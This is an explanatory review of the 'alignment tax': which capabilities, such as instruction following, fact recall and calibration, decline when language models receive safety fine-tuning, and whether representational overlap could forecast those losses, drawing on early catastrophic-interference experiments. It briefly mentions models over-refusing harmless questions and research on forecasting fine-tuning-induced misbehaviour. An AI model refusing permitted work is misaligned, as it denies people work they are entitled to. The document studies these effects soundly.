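# Forecasting which capabilities safety fine-tuning will degrade from representational overlap

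## What is being forecast, and what does overlap mean?

Safety fine-tuning further trains an already capable language model to refuse harmful requests and follow safety rules. It often makes the model worse at other tasks, such as recalling facts or following instructions. Developers mostly find out which abilities declined by testing the model afterwards. Research on small neural networks around 1990 found that new learning damages old learning more when the two share internal representations. If the same holds for large language models, developers could measure that overlap before safety training and predict which abilities will decline, and by how much.

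Take a team that has Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and ten benchmark scores for it. The team plans to train the model on 10,000 safety examples and wants to know which of the ten scores will fall. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, ran this training, so the answer exists (all scores are percentages, and higher is better):

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
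|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Handling harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | 88.50 | 83.00 |
| WildChat | Safety on real users' requests | 15.80 | 50.00 |
| Stereotype | Avoiding stereotypes | 89.85 | 89.08 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | 56.59 | 97.27 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling short facts | 1.90 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 22.90 | 24.58 |
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 71.07 | 70.00 |
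| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 67.28 | 57.12 |
| HHH | Preferring helpful, honest, harmless answers | 86.61 | 87.89 |
| AdvGLUE | Coping with text altered to mislead | 46.30 | 41.92 |

Six scores fell, two of them on safety tests, and four rose. Among the six general abilities in the lower part of the table, instruction following dropped ten points while science improved slightly, a difference that would probably have been hard to predict from reading the safety examples.

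Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tentatively suggests that a forecast could let a team decide which abilities to protect before training. At present, a team trains the model, measures the damage, adjusts the settings and tries again. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments of its own.

### How training changes a network

A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a few dozen layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment. The weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The loss is high when the model gives the right continuation a low probability. The gradient is a list of how fast the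 loss would rise if each weight went up a little. Each training step computes the gradient and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training often repeats this step thousands of times.

Each layer produces a list of numbers for each fragment of text, typically a few thousand long. These numbers are the activations of the network's internal units, and the pattern they form is called the hidden representation of the input because it lies between the input and the output. The representation is also distributed, meaning that France, or refusing, is usually represented by a pattern over many units rather than by a single unit, and each unit takes part in many patterns. This lets a network treat similar things similarly. It also means that a weight feeding a shared unit affects every pattern the unit takes part in, so a change made for one purpose can disturb another.

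van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the standard account of the result. Training on a new task moves the weights towards values that suit the new loss, and so probably away from the values that suited the old one. Some researchers first expected the harm to be mild, on the theory that many small changes would mostly cancel out. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 showed drastic losses instead, even after a little new training, and the effect became known as catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference.

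Safety fine-tuning comes in several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a set of requests, such as refusals of dangerous ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which works with any of these methods, restricts how the weights can change by freezing the original ones and training only a small set of added ones.

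### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" has been loose from the start. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used it for the performance cost of making a model helpful, honest and harmless. Their technique there was a long prompt of example conversations, with no training at all. It made small models worse at tasks such as coding and left large ones about where they were. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates lost performance from the money and labour that alignment takes, and from the delay before release. Only lost performance matters for this forecasting problem, and it has a simple definition:

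alignment tax on a capability = score before safety fine-tuning − score after

A positive tax is a loss and a negative tax is an improvement. Sun and colleagues define the tax this way for a whole set of tests, but it is more useful to calculate it for each capability separately. In the Llama example, the tax is 10.2 points on instruction following, 4.4 on misleading text, 1.2 on short facts, 1.1 on school and university subjects, −1.7 on science and −1.3 on HHH. The average of the six is 2.3 points, which doesn't describe any of them well.

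Averages and headline tests can hide much more than that. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal text. Its scores for factual knowledge and instruction following rose by less than 1%, but its multilingual robustness dropped by 16.4%. The training was for a specialist domain, not for safety, but a team that checks only two familiar benchmarks after safety training risks missing a similar drop.

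A forecaster also has to decide beforehand whether to measure losses in points or as a proportion of the starting score, because the choice can change which capability suffered most. Thede and colleagues report each change relative to the starting score, and they call a drop of 10 to 20% major and anything larger catastrophic. In the Llama example, instruction following lost about 15% of its starting score, a major drop. SimpleQA lost fewer points, only 1.2, but it started at 1.9, so it lost about 62% of its score, a catastrophic drop.

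*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) raises two further choices. The first is whether to forecast each capability's average loss or the largest loss in each run. Suppose a team repeats the same training twice with different random seeds, and only mathematics falls six points in one run while only coding falls six in the other. Each capability loses three points on average, but both runs have a six-point loss. The second choice is whether to track scores or individual answers. A model can lose some correct answers and gain as many new ones without its score changing. The share of previously correct answers that the model now gets wrong measures those losses.

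Some differences are too small to check a forecast against. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied DPO with safety labels to two models and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.4 to 62.6, and Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 81.7 to 80.7. The reported uncertainty on each Qwen score is about 1.1 points, so we could not tell whether a forecast of a one-point drop was correct.

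Ordinary fine-tuning, on mathematics or medicine for instance, can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. This is the opposite problem, and it is easy to confuse with the one forecast here because both are described in the same vocabulary. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists safety, alongside reasoning and robustness, as something a model may lose through fine-tuning. The mechanism may well be the same in both directions, but evidence that mathematics training weakens refusals does not establish that refusal training harms mathematical ability.

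### Where overlap can be measured

Researchers look for overlap between safety training and a capability in four places.

- **Training data:** how closely the safety examples resemble the material that exercises the capability, in wording or in content.
- **Activations:** how far the two kinds of input activate the same internal units, or push the activations in the same directions. Niu and colleagues and Young both work here.
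- **Gradients:** whether the weight changes that would improve safety would also help the capability, harm it or leave it alone, which is the comparison that Sun and colleagues build on.
- **Model components:** whether the same parts of the network matter for both tasks, as in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), where freezing the shared parts during training on one task improved performance on the other.

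These measurements can disagree. Two texts with no words in common may activate mostly the same units, and two tasks that share units may still benefit from the same change to the weights. Unlike a count of shared components, gradient overlap has a sign, so it can show whether two tasks help each other or conflict.

Another limitation of many similarity measures is that they give the same number whichever task comes first. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards some 50 behaviours each and measured the effect on 67. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without any training, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less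 thorough. Among pairs with a reliable effect both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. No symmetric measure can correctly predict both effects in such a pair, and the best of those tested explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

### What makes a forecast worth having

A forecast has to be made before the training, since testing the model afterwards is measurement. *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024) set a strict version of the task, which is to predict whether learning one new example will make a model forget a particular example from its earlier training. In practice the forecast should also take less computation than training the model and testing it. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), which predicts unintended behaviours from the training data, took between a tenth and roughly a quarter of the computing time of the fine-tuning it replaced.

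A forecast has to name specific capabilities and give a direction and size of change for each. It can get the direction right and the size wrong. In one test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method in *From Data to Behavior* correctly forecast that an unintended behaviour would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23.2% and the rate after training was 63.4%. Ong and colleagues' forecaster got the direction of the main side effects right in 68 to 78% of cases, against 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. For size, ranking behaviours by how much they usually moved worked better than using the forecaster.

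Forecasts need to be tested on new training runs, because a forecasting method can fit the cases used to design it and still fail on the next one. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) builds a first-order forecast, which extrapolates the effect of training in a straight line from the starting weights. In six model checkpoints, its predictions for small, held-out weight changes correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 or better. Five predictions of forgetting based on it then failed on new data. In the smallest model, the weights had to move about 18 times further than in any of the earlier checks before the model forgot a fact. Accuracy on small weight changes is therefore weak evidence of accuracy over a whole training run.

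Last, the forecast has to beat simple guesses. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers the opposite problem, predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave, but its scoring rules also apply here. Chen and colleagues hold back the five most capable of their 17 models, along with some of the training datasets, and test only on those. Misbehaviour increases in about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time but is useless. On a rebalanced test where guessing scores 50%, leading language models scored about 50% when asked for a forecast, and the best system Chen and colleagues built scored 69.7%.

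The simplest forecast of the alignment tax is that every score falls by the usual amount. Sun and colleagues also gave Qwen 2.5 7B the supervised safety training, and its six general scores fell by an average of 3.3 points. Predicting a 3.3-point drop for every Llama score gives an average error of 3.6 points. Using Qwen's loss on each benchmark as the prediction for Llama cuts the error to 2.0 points without measuring overlap, apparently because some benchmarks are easier to damage. But when the same researchers used DPO instead, Qwen lost 1.1 points on instruction following and Llama lost 26.1. Qwen's loss would have badly underestimated Llama's, and a forecast based on overlap would have had to distinguish the two models before training.

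## Which capabilities does safety fine-tuning degrade?

Short factual recall and instruction following decline most consistently after safety fine-tuning. In models trained to reason at length, mathematics and science scores can fall by tens of points. Scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests usually change little. The size of each loss varies a lot between models and training methods, and a forecast would have to predict that variation. Several of the best-known figures come from training that taught helpfulness and safety together, so they don't isolate the effect of safety training.

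### The first measured losses

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported the best-known early losses while building InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 itself had only learned to continue text. The team first fine-tuned it on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and then applied RLHF. These are the scores of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included some worked examples:

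| Test | Task | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answering questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| QuAC | Answering a series of linked questions | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 |
| DROP | Counting and comparing facts in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| WMT15 | Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| WSC | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 |
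| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE | Judging whether a passage supports a claim | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| SST | Judging whether a review is positive | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |

By the end of RLHF, scores had fallen by 7 to 18 points on the first five tests, where the model writes out its answer. On the last three, where it only picks an option, one score fell three points, one rose ten and one did not change. Some written tasks improved too. Summaries scored slightly higher, and the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

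The scoring rules probably explain part of the losses. For example, the expected answer to a DROP question about a city's second-largest age group is "25 to 44". The score depends on how many words the reply shares with the expected answer, with a penalty for extra words, so a correct reply in a full sentence can earn less than half marks. Worked examples in the prompt show the model what format to use. After the demonstration stage, the DROP score rose slightly with these examples but fell from 27.5 to 15.8 without them. RLHF then lowered the score even with examples, so format probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

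Larger models did not escape. On SQuADv2 the model with 1.3 billion parameters lost 10.8 points, the one with 6 billion lost 10.0 and the largest lost 17.8. The largest model also lost the most on QuAC, DROP and translation. (Mixing pretraining text back into RLHF recovered much of this.)

However, this was not mainly safety training. During training, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user when a request was potentially harmful. An automatic toxicity score on ordinary prompts barely changed, from 0.231 to 0.228. The 18-point fall in reading comprehension is therefore weak evidence of how much training a model to refuse degrades its capabilities.

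*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) came somewhat closer. The researchers taught OpenLLaMA 3B, a small open model, to follow instructions before taking any measurements, so the results exclude any capability loss from that stage. They then trained it on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

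As the reward rose, performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while performance on common sense rose at first and then fell. Whether training improves or degrades common sense can therefore depend on when it stops. A first-order forecast would extend the early gain and miss the later fall.

A second result from the same work gives roughly the same order of losses. Lin and colleagues took Zephyr 7B, a chat model trained with DPO, and moved its weights partway back to their values before DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2, while common sense rose by only 0.2 points. This evidence is indirect, because partly reversing the weight changes may not restore each capability in proportion to its loss.

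### Training on refusals alone

Sun and colleagues isolated safety training better. They took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and had GPT-4o-mini write a refusal for each. In DPO, the refusal is the preferred answer and the dataset's most unsafe answer to the prompt is the rejected one. The table gives scores for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both trained without any measure to protect their general abilities. Llama's scores after SFT alone are in the opening example.

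| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO | Qwen, SFT then DPO | Llama before | Llama, DPO | Llama, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.53 | 1.90 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.22 | 51.94 | 67.28 | 41.22 | 43.25 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 74.60 | 66.92 | 46.30 | 33.17 | 34.51 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.43 | 72.14 | 71.07 | 66.21 | 69.00 |
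| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 | 87.52 | 88.36 | 86.61 | 77.92 | 84.53 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 31.31 | 30.98 | 22.90 | 23.57 | 26.94 |

Scores for short facts (SimpleQA), instruction following (IFEval), misleading text (AdvGLUE) and school and university subjects (MMLU) fell in all six runs, including Llama's SFT run. SimpleQA, IFEval and MMLU scores also fell in four more runs on Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. The direction of change is easy to forecast for these abilities because their scores have fallen every time so far.

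The sizes of the losses are much harder to predict. Across the six runs, IFEval fell by 1 to 26 points, MMLU fell by 0.1 to 4.9 points, and SimpleQA lost 53% to 87% of its starting score. The order of the methods also changed between models. Of the three, DPO reduced instruction following the least in Qwen and the most in Llama.

All three safety training runs on Llama raised its GPQA score, while Qwen's score stayed level or fell. Llama's apparent gain in science is a poor test of any forecast, because the model performed at about chance throughout. The questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and Llama began at 22.9% and reached 26.9% at most.

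The experiment is a limited measure of how much capability models lose when developers give them safety training. Meta and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had already trained both models to behave as assistants, so the figures measure the effect of additional safety training. The refusals also came from a different model, which affects the results.

### Reasoning models and the wording of refusals

The largest losses appear in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason. That training had made it far better at mathematics and far more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on either of two safety datasets, each with 1,000 examples, for five passes through the data.

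In DirectRefusal, every example has the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model considers each request at length before refusing. All scores are percentages, and lower is better in the last column:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
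| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight processors and lowered the model's scores by more than the reasoning training had raised them. The model lost an average of 31 points with DirectRefusal and 7 with SafeChain.

The comparison doesn't show whether long, reasoned refusals do less damage than short ones, because the two datasets differ in more than the form of the refusal. They use different prompts, and the model was much less safe after SafeChain, when it still gave harmful answers to 31% of the test questions. DirectRefusal also had an advantage on that test, because its training prompts and the test prompts both came from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions.

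Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a cleaner comparison on the smaller s1.1-7B. They kept the prompts and had the model itself reword the reasoning and the refusals before training on them. Where the rewording failed a quality check, they kept the original text. The model's average over four reasoning and knowledge tests was 57.8 before safety training. Afterwards it was:

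| Safety dataset | With the original wording | With the model's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

The form of a refusal affects how much capability is lost, even when the subject matter stays the same. For DirectRefusal, rewording the refusals removed about three quarters of the loss. Average safety fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%, so weaker safety training is unlikely to explain the difference.

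Brevity can't be the full explanation either. The examples in R1-ACT include reasoning about what the user wants and whether it is harmful before they give an answer, and in their original wording they did almost as much damage as the one-line refusals. Xie and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from training on text that differs from what the model would have written itself. Huang and colleagues had made a similar guess after testing a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. SafeChain's text came from another model in the R1 family, and training on it lowered the distilled model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B.

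The original and reworded datasets contain the same harmful requests, so an overlap measure based only on the topics of those requests would give the same forecast for both, but the actual losses differ by up to 30 points. A useful measure also has to account for the answers, and probably for how natural those answers are for the model.

### Losses that accuracy does not reveal

Accuracy tests can miss a change in how well a model judges its own certainty. A model is well calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

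expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Zero is perfect. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared seven pretrained Gemma and Qwen models with the assistant versions that their developers released. On MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, the error rose in all seven pairs:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
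|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy rose in three pairs and fell in four, by at most three points in each. The largest Gemma model's error of 0.48 is what we would see if it were 96% confident on average and right 48% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that average confidence on GPQA rose from around 40% to over 90%.

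These results are weak evidence about safety training because the comparison covers all the training between the pretrained model and the released assistant. That includes teaching the model to follow instructions and to produce answers people prefer, either of which could make it overconfident even if the training data contained no refusals.

### How much of a loss comes from safety training?

The alignment tax measures the size of a loss but not its cause. A measured drop can combine random variation in the benchmark, the effects of any further training on new text, and the effect of learning to refuse. Some papers do not separate these. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines the safety tax on reasoning as the whole drop from the base model and attributes that drop directly to safety alignment.

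**Benchmark noise.** Scores on tests with few questions are uncertain. The standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of questions answered correctly and n is the number of questions. The version of GPQA used with the reasoning models has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a score of 40% has a margin of about 18 points. The ten-point AIME loss after SafeChain amounts to three questions, and the DeepSeek model's one-point GPQA loss to about two. Comparing answers question by question would narrow these margins, but this can't be done from the published averages.

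Repeated measurements disagree in practice too. Sun and colleagues report Qwen's GPQA score after SFT as 34.18 in one table and 33.00 in another. The other nine scores that appear in both tables are identical. Safety training did not lower the science score if the first figure is correct, but lowered it by 1.2 points if the second is.

Results also vary between training runs. Both reasoning papers fine-tune s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. The losses on GPQA are similar, at 23 and 25 points. On MATH500, Huang and colleagues measured a loss of 43 points and Xie and colleagues a loss of 18, from starting scores one point apart. Differences in testing, such as how much text the model may write before its answer counts as wrong, might explain some of the gap. A forecast of a 30-point loss would have been 13 points too low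 for the first run and 12 too high for the second. Researchers need to know how much repeated runs differ before they attribute errors of that size to the forecasting method.

Few publications report enough for readers to judge whether a measured drop is noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Noise doesn't explain every drop, however. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so Qwen's fall from 3.33% to 0.79% is a loss of over a hundred correct answers.

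**General preference training.** Training on people's preferences can reduce capability even when safety is not its main aim, as InstructGPT showed. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* that the size of the loss depends on properties of the data that need not relate to safety. They grouped preference examples by how strongly the model already favored one of the two answers, and trained on each group separately with DPO. Training on the most evenly balanced group lowered average capability by 0.08 points, while training on the fourth group, where the model's preference was stronger, lowered it by 0.84. Accuracy at predicting people's preferences improved by 3.33 points in both cases. Capability also fell more in groups where the preferred and rejected answers differed more in length.

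Safety datasets may well differ from general ones in these respects. A refusal is often much shorter than the harmful answer it replaces. If training on refusals damages a capability, the difference in length could be the cause, and a general dataset whose answers differ as much in length might do the same damage.

Safety training can also reduce a model's general abilities without making it safer. Huang and colleagues trained LIMO32B, another reasoning model, on SafeChain. Its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, and its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4, though with 198 questions the fall could partly be chance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that factors other than interference between safety and general abilities may contribute to such losses, including the choice of data, the optimizer settings and badly adjusted refusals. A model that starts refusing harmless questions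 also scores lower on ordinary benchmarks.

A matched control run would separate the effect of safety content from the effect of further training. The team would train a second copy of the model on the same number of harmless requests, with helpful answers from the same writer and of similar length, using the same settings. The part of the loss due to safety content is then:

score after the control training − score after safety training

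If a model scores 64 on instruction following before either kind of training, 60 after the control training and 57 after safety training, the alignment tax is seven points, but only three come from the safety content. Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds to check that the three points aren't noise. Sun and colleagues' runs with added general data can't serve as this control, because they keep all the safety examples and add 10,000 others. Xie and colleagues held the requests fixed and changed the wording. A second experiment is still needed that holds the style of the answers fixed and replaces the harmful requests with harmless ones.

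Forecasters can predict what a particular training run will do to a particular model without this separation, because they only need the total loss, whatever its cause. Testing the overlap explanation does require it. If a style of writing causes most of the loss, then overlap between refusing and, say, mathematics could correlate with the losses in one dataset but not in another where someone else wrote the refusals.

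## What did the early experiments on interference show about overlap?

The early experiments showed that a small network can lose nearly everything it has learned when it trains on something new, and that a network relearns old material faster when its internal representations overlap less. They did not test whether overlap predicts which old items a network will lose, which a forecast of the alignment tax depends on. Later work found much smaller losses in pretrained networks, so the early figures don't apply directly to language models.

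### Addition facts and word pairs

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the best-known of these experiments in 1989. They wanted to know whether neural networks could be realistic models of human learning. Their network had a single hidden layer, and they trained it by backpropagation, the standard method of working out the gradient layer by layer. They taught it addition in two stages:

1. They trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly.
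2. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos" facts (2 + 1 to 2 + 9, and 1 + 2 to 9 + 2) and kept testing it on the ones.

Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the twos, to 1% after ten, and to zero by trial 15. During the first trials, the network did much worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets.

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, rebuilt the network and saw much the same collapse. They used two sets of 16 facts, with none in common, and averaged the results of five runs. The number of correct answers on the ones facts fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos facts, and to 2.8 after five passes.

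The inputs overlapped heavily. The network received each digit as three active units in a row of 12, and neighbouring digits shared two of them. So 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 shared five of their six active digit units but needed different answers. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units, changing the learning rate, training longer on the old material and freezing some weights, but none of this solved the problem.

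McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment followed a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. People learned to answer nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first adjectives gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input to indicate which list it should answer from. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost none of it right. When tested on the first list, the network tended to give answers from the second. This was a severe test because the two lists shared most of their input but required different outputs.

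Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similar losses in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognizing them. The networks quickly forgot well-learned items, and adding hidden units did not help. Unlike people, the networks also did not get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on.

Both papers attributed interference to the use of one set of weights for everything a network learns. This explains why interference is possible, but not which facts are most at risk, because all of them depend on the same weights. Chris Kortge argued in 1990 that the fault was instead in backpropagation, which also adjusts units that were not responsible for an error. Kortge's alternative learning rule reduced forgetting, but it works only in networks that learn to reproduce their own input.

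### How much had the network really forgotten?

A network can give wrong answers and still retain part of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested for this with "savings", which compares the time needed to relearn something with the time needed to learn it from scratch. Hermann Ebbinghaus had used the measure for human memory in 1885. They trained the network on the ones, then on the twos, and then on a mixture of the ones and the unfamiliar threes. The network got 12.5% of the ones right at the start of the last stage, 86.3% after three passes, and 97.5% after five.

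This recovery is weaker evidence of surviving memory than it appears, because over the same five passes the network improved about as fast on the threes, which it had never seen. The ones showed an advantage only when the comparison covered 25 passes. The two sets were equally hard to learn for a network trained on both from the start, so that later advantage probably reflects some memory of the ones. But much of the early recovery may have come from general learning about addition that the network had retained.

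Hetherington and Seidenberg also describe a model that learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. Twenty further trials on PINT alone raised its error on TINT, which has almost the same spelling but a different vowel sound. Two trials on TINT then brought the error below its level before the PINT trials. We would expect this pattern if similar inputs with conflicting answers interfere, although the example covers only one pair of words.

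The researchers concluded that the collapse depended heavily on training in strict blocks, since mixing some old problems in with the new ones prevented most of it. Safety fine-tuning on refusals alone is also training in a strict block. The savings result means that a large fall in a score and a large loss of stored knowledge are separate things to forecast, and the alignment tax measures only the fall in score.

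### French's measure of overlap

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed a more specific cause than shared weights. French argued that new learning damages old learning because the two produce overlapping patterns of activation in the hidden layer, and defined a number for the overlap. At each hidden unit, take the smaller of the two activations, then average over all n units:

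activation overlap = (1/n) × Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Suppose one input produces the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). The smaller values at each position are 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is their average, 1.2/4 = 0.3.

French suggested that the interference between two representations is directly proportional to their overlap. If one input activates only the first of four units and another activates only the third, the overlap is zero, and the network can produce a separate output for each without interference. This is because backpropagation barely changes the connections of a unit whose activation is near zero.

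Work on other models had already provided some support for this. In ALCOVE, a memory model by John Kruschke, each hidden unit responds only to inputs close to its own position. Widening the range of inputs each unit responds to makes the patterns overlap more, and interference increases. At the opposite extreme, a look-up table stores every fact separately, so it has no interference but can't generalize to anything new.

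### The sharpening experiment

French then changed the overlap in an ordinary network and measured what happened to forgetting. The method, called activation sharpening, makes a few hidden units strongly active for each input and quietens the rest. Each training cycle has these steps:

1. Feed in the input and record the hidden activations.
2. Raise the activation A of the k most active units to A + 0.2 × (1 − A), and lower the activation of every other unit to A − 0.2 × A. A unit at 0.7 would rise to 0.76 if it were among the top k, and a unit at 0.4 outside the top k would fall to 0.32.
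3. Treat the difference between the old and new activations as an error, and adjust the weights between the input and the hidden layer to reduce it.
4. Carry out an ordinary step of backpropagation through the whole network.

The network had eight input units, eight hidden units and eight output units. French trained it on eleven associations, then on one new association, and then counted how many cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The averages over twenty runs were:

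| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

French also measured the average overlap among the eleven original patterns for each version of the network. Versions with less overlap generally relearned faster.

Two units may have worked better than one because they allow more distinct patterns. With one dominant unit per pattern, eight hidden units allow only eight patterns, so some of the eleven associations have to share a pattern. With two dominant units, there are 28 possible pairs, enough for each association to have its own. French suggests sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every input its own combination, which here is two.

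French altered the network in a way meant to reduce overlap, and relearning became up to six times faster. This is better evidence than a correlation would be, but it is still weak evidence for a general law because the experiment used one tiny network and one kind of task, and French published averages without the spread between runs. French also stopped every run at 500 cycles, so the slower averages may underestimate relearning time.

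Sharpening could also speed up relearning for a reason unrelated to preserved memory, because it adds an extra weight change to every cycle, including those in which the network relearns the old association. To rule this out, French would have had to show that sharpened networks don't also learn completely new associations faster. Hetherington and Seidenberg made that kind of comparison with the threes, but French reports none.

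The overlap measure depends on how active the patterns are as well as how similar they are. Two identical patterns of eight units have an overlap of only 0.125 if one unit is at 1 and the rest are at 0, but an overlap of 0.5 if all eight are at 0.5. Sharpening reduces the activity of most units, so it can lower the measured overlap without making the patterns any easier to tell apart.

French's results are less useful for forecasting because he measured relearning time, whereas the alignment tax is an immediate fall in a score. When he first tested the old association, at least one output unit had an error above 0.95 in almost every case, apparently with or without sharpening. If so, lower overlap sped up relearning but did little to reduce the initial drop.

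French compared different versions of a network, while a forecaster has to compare capabilities within one model. The closest test would have been to measure the new association's overlap with each of the eleven old ones and check whether those with the highest overlap were forgotten most. French did not publish that comparison. A network with less overlap on average may forget less on average even if overlap is a poor predictor of which associations it forgets.

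### Can interference be predicted?

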